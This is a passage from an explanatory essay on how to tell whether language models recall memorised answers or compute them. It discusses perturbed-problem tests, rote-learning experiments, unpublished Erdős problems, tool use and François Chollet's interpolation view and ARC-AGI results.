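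High sensitivity is ambiguous too, because it can mean that the model doesn't know enough to solve the altered problem, as Djiré and colleagues point out. All the models were more sensitive when writing tests for a program than when writing programs, which the researchers attribute to the greater difficulty of the task, not to memorisation. Even surface changes can make a calculation harder for a language model. In the 2023 study by McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits, 39% in words, and 17% in words whose letters alternated between small and capital. The numbers were the same each time, and a model is unlikely to have memorised the products of random pairs of three-digit numbers, so the drop probably came from difficulty in reading them.

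In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) show directly that a memorised answer can survive rewording. They invented facts about fictional people and things, such as who somebody's mother was, so that no model could have seen or worked out the answers. They first trained language models to repeat each pair of names with a meaningless symbol between them, then trained the models on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, which gave the symbol a meaning.

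In one experiment, researchers had a model memorise 100 facts about authors, then trained it on a single question about one of them. When questions were worded in new ways, it gave the right name about 75% of the time. When the researchers instead trained it on questions about 50 of the facts, it was right 98% of the time if it had first memorised the facts thoroughly, but only 35% if they had stopped the memorising early. The models could also answer in languages that hadn't been used to train them on these facts.

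These models had learned something general, the meaning of a question, and used it to find a stored answer. They would score highly on a test that only rewords its questions. To tell recall from calculation, the tester has to change the problem so that the correct answer changes too. With invented family relations, the tester can't do this without teaching the model a new fact.

### Problems with no published answer

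If nobody has ever published the answer to a problem, a model can't have memorised it from published text. Unsolved problems in mathematics are the clearest case, because other people can check a proposed proof. By September 2026, AI systems had solved previously unsolved problems from the FrontierMath Erdős set, compiled by the research institute Epoch AI. (Paul Erdős was a mathematician who left hundreds of open problems.)

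But a problem described as open may already have a solution in a little-known paper. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website that tracks the problems, replied that the model had found existing papers he hadn't known about. Finding those papers was useful, but it wasn't evidence that the model could solve the problems itself. Before counting a solution as new, we need to search for earlier ones, including results that solve the problem under another name or as a special case of a more general result.

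A new solution might still rely partly on recall, for example if the model combines two published arguments that it has memorised. The combination is still computation, since neither source contains the result. One solved problem isn't enough to show how widely the model can do this, because it may have failed on many similar ones. We also need to know how many problems it tried and who chose them.

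Much easier problems can also have unpublished answers. If we choose the multiplier, constant and input of a linear function at random from the whole numbers up to a million, there are 10¹⁸ possible questions. A training text of 15 trillion tokens could contain at most about 1 in 67,000 of them, even if every token were a complete question with its answer. A model that gets nearly all of a random sample right can't be recalling the answers.

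A model that answers correctly may still not be doing the calculation itself, because many deployed models can write and run programs. Such a model only has to translate the question into code, and a computer does the arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues found informally that a version of GPT-4 with this ability did much better on their tasks. When a model uses such a tool, the test measures the whole system, so drawing conclusions about the network requires switching the tool off.

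### Memorisation and interpolation

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of reasoning, gave a well-known statement of the sceptical view in a February 2024 post (quoted in Willison, 2024). He described language models as a large curve fitted to a very large dataset, and wrote that they "work via memorization and interpolation". He thought this could be very useful for known tasks that resemble the training data, but wouldn't let a model adapt to novelty.

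Interpolation here means estimating values between known points, not fitting every training label exactly. The least-squares line interpolates in this sense when it predicts 4.3 at x = 3.5. The line is a curve fitted to data, but it stores none of the labels, so language models could be fitted curves too without recalling their examples. Chollet's claim about novelty is more informative, because we can test it with tasks that the training data doesn't cover.

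The 2023 results for the two linear formulas fit Chollet's claim well, but the results for o1 a year later fit it much less well. The regression experiments with hidden names also count against a strict version of the claim, since the models used unlabelled numbers in the prompt to make better predictions. This evidence would be weaker if the models had seen those datasets in training. McCoy and colleagues share some of Chollet's scepticism, but they find it impressive that a system trained to predict the next word can decode shifted sentences at all.

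Chollet changed his assessment of newer models in December 2024, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles he had designed so that memorised answers wouldn't help. GPT-4o, an earlier model without o3's training in reasoning, had scored about 5%. He wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could, but that it wasn't generally intelligent, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

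To explain the change, he suggested that an ordinary language model stores many small programs and runs the one that fits the prompt, whereas o3 seemed to search for a new sequence of steps while it was answering. He acknowledged that this was speculation about a system whose details OpenAI hadn't published. On this account, GPT-4 could have had a program for converting temperatures but none for applying (7/5)x + 31. It would have been calculating the temperature conversions, using a procedure that worked for many temperatures but only one formula.
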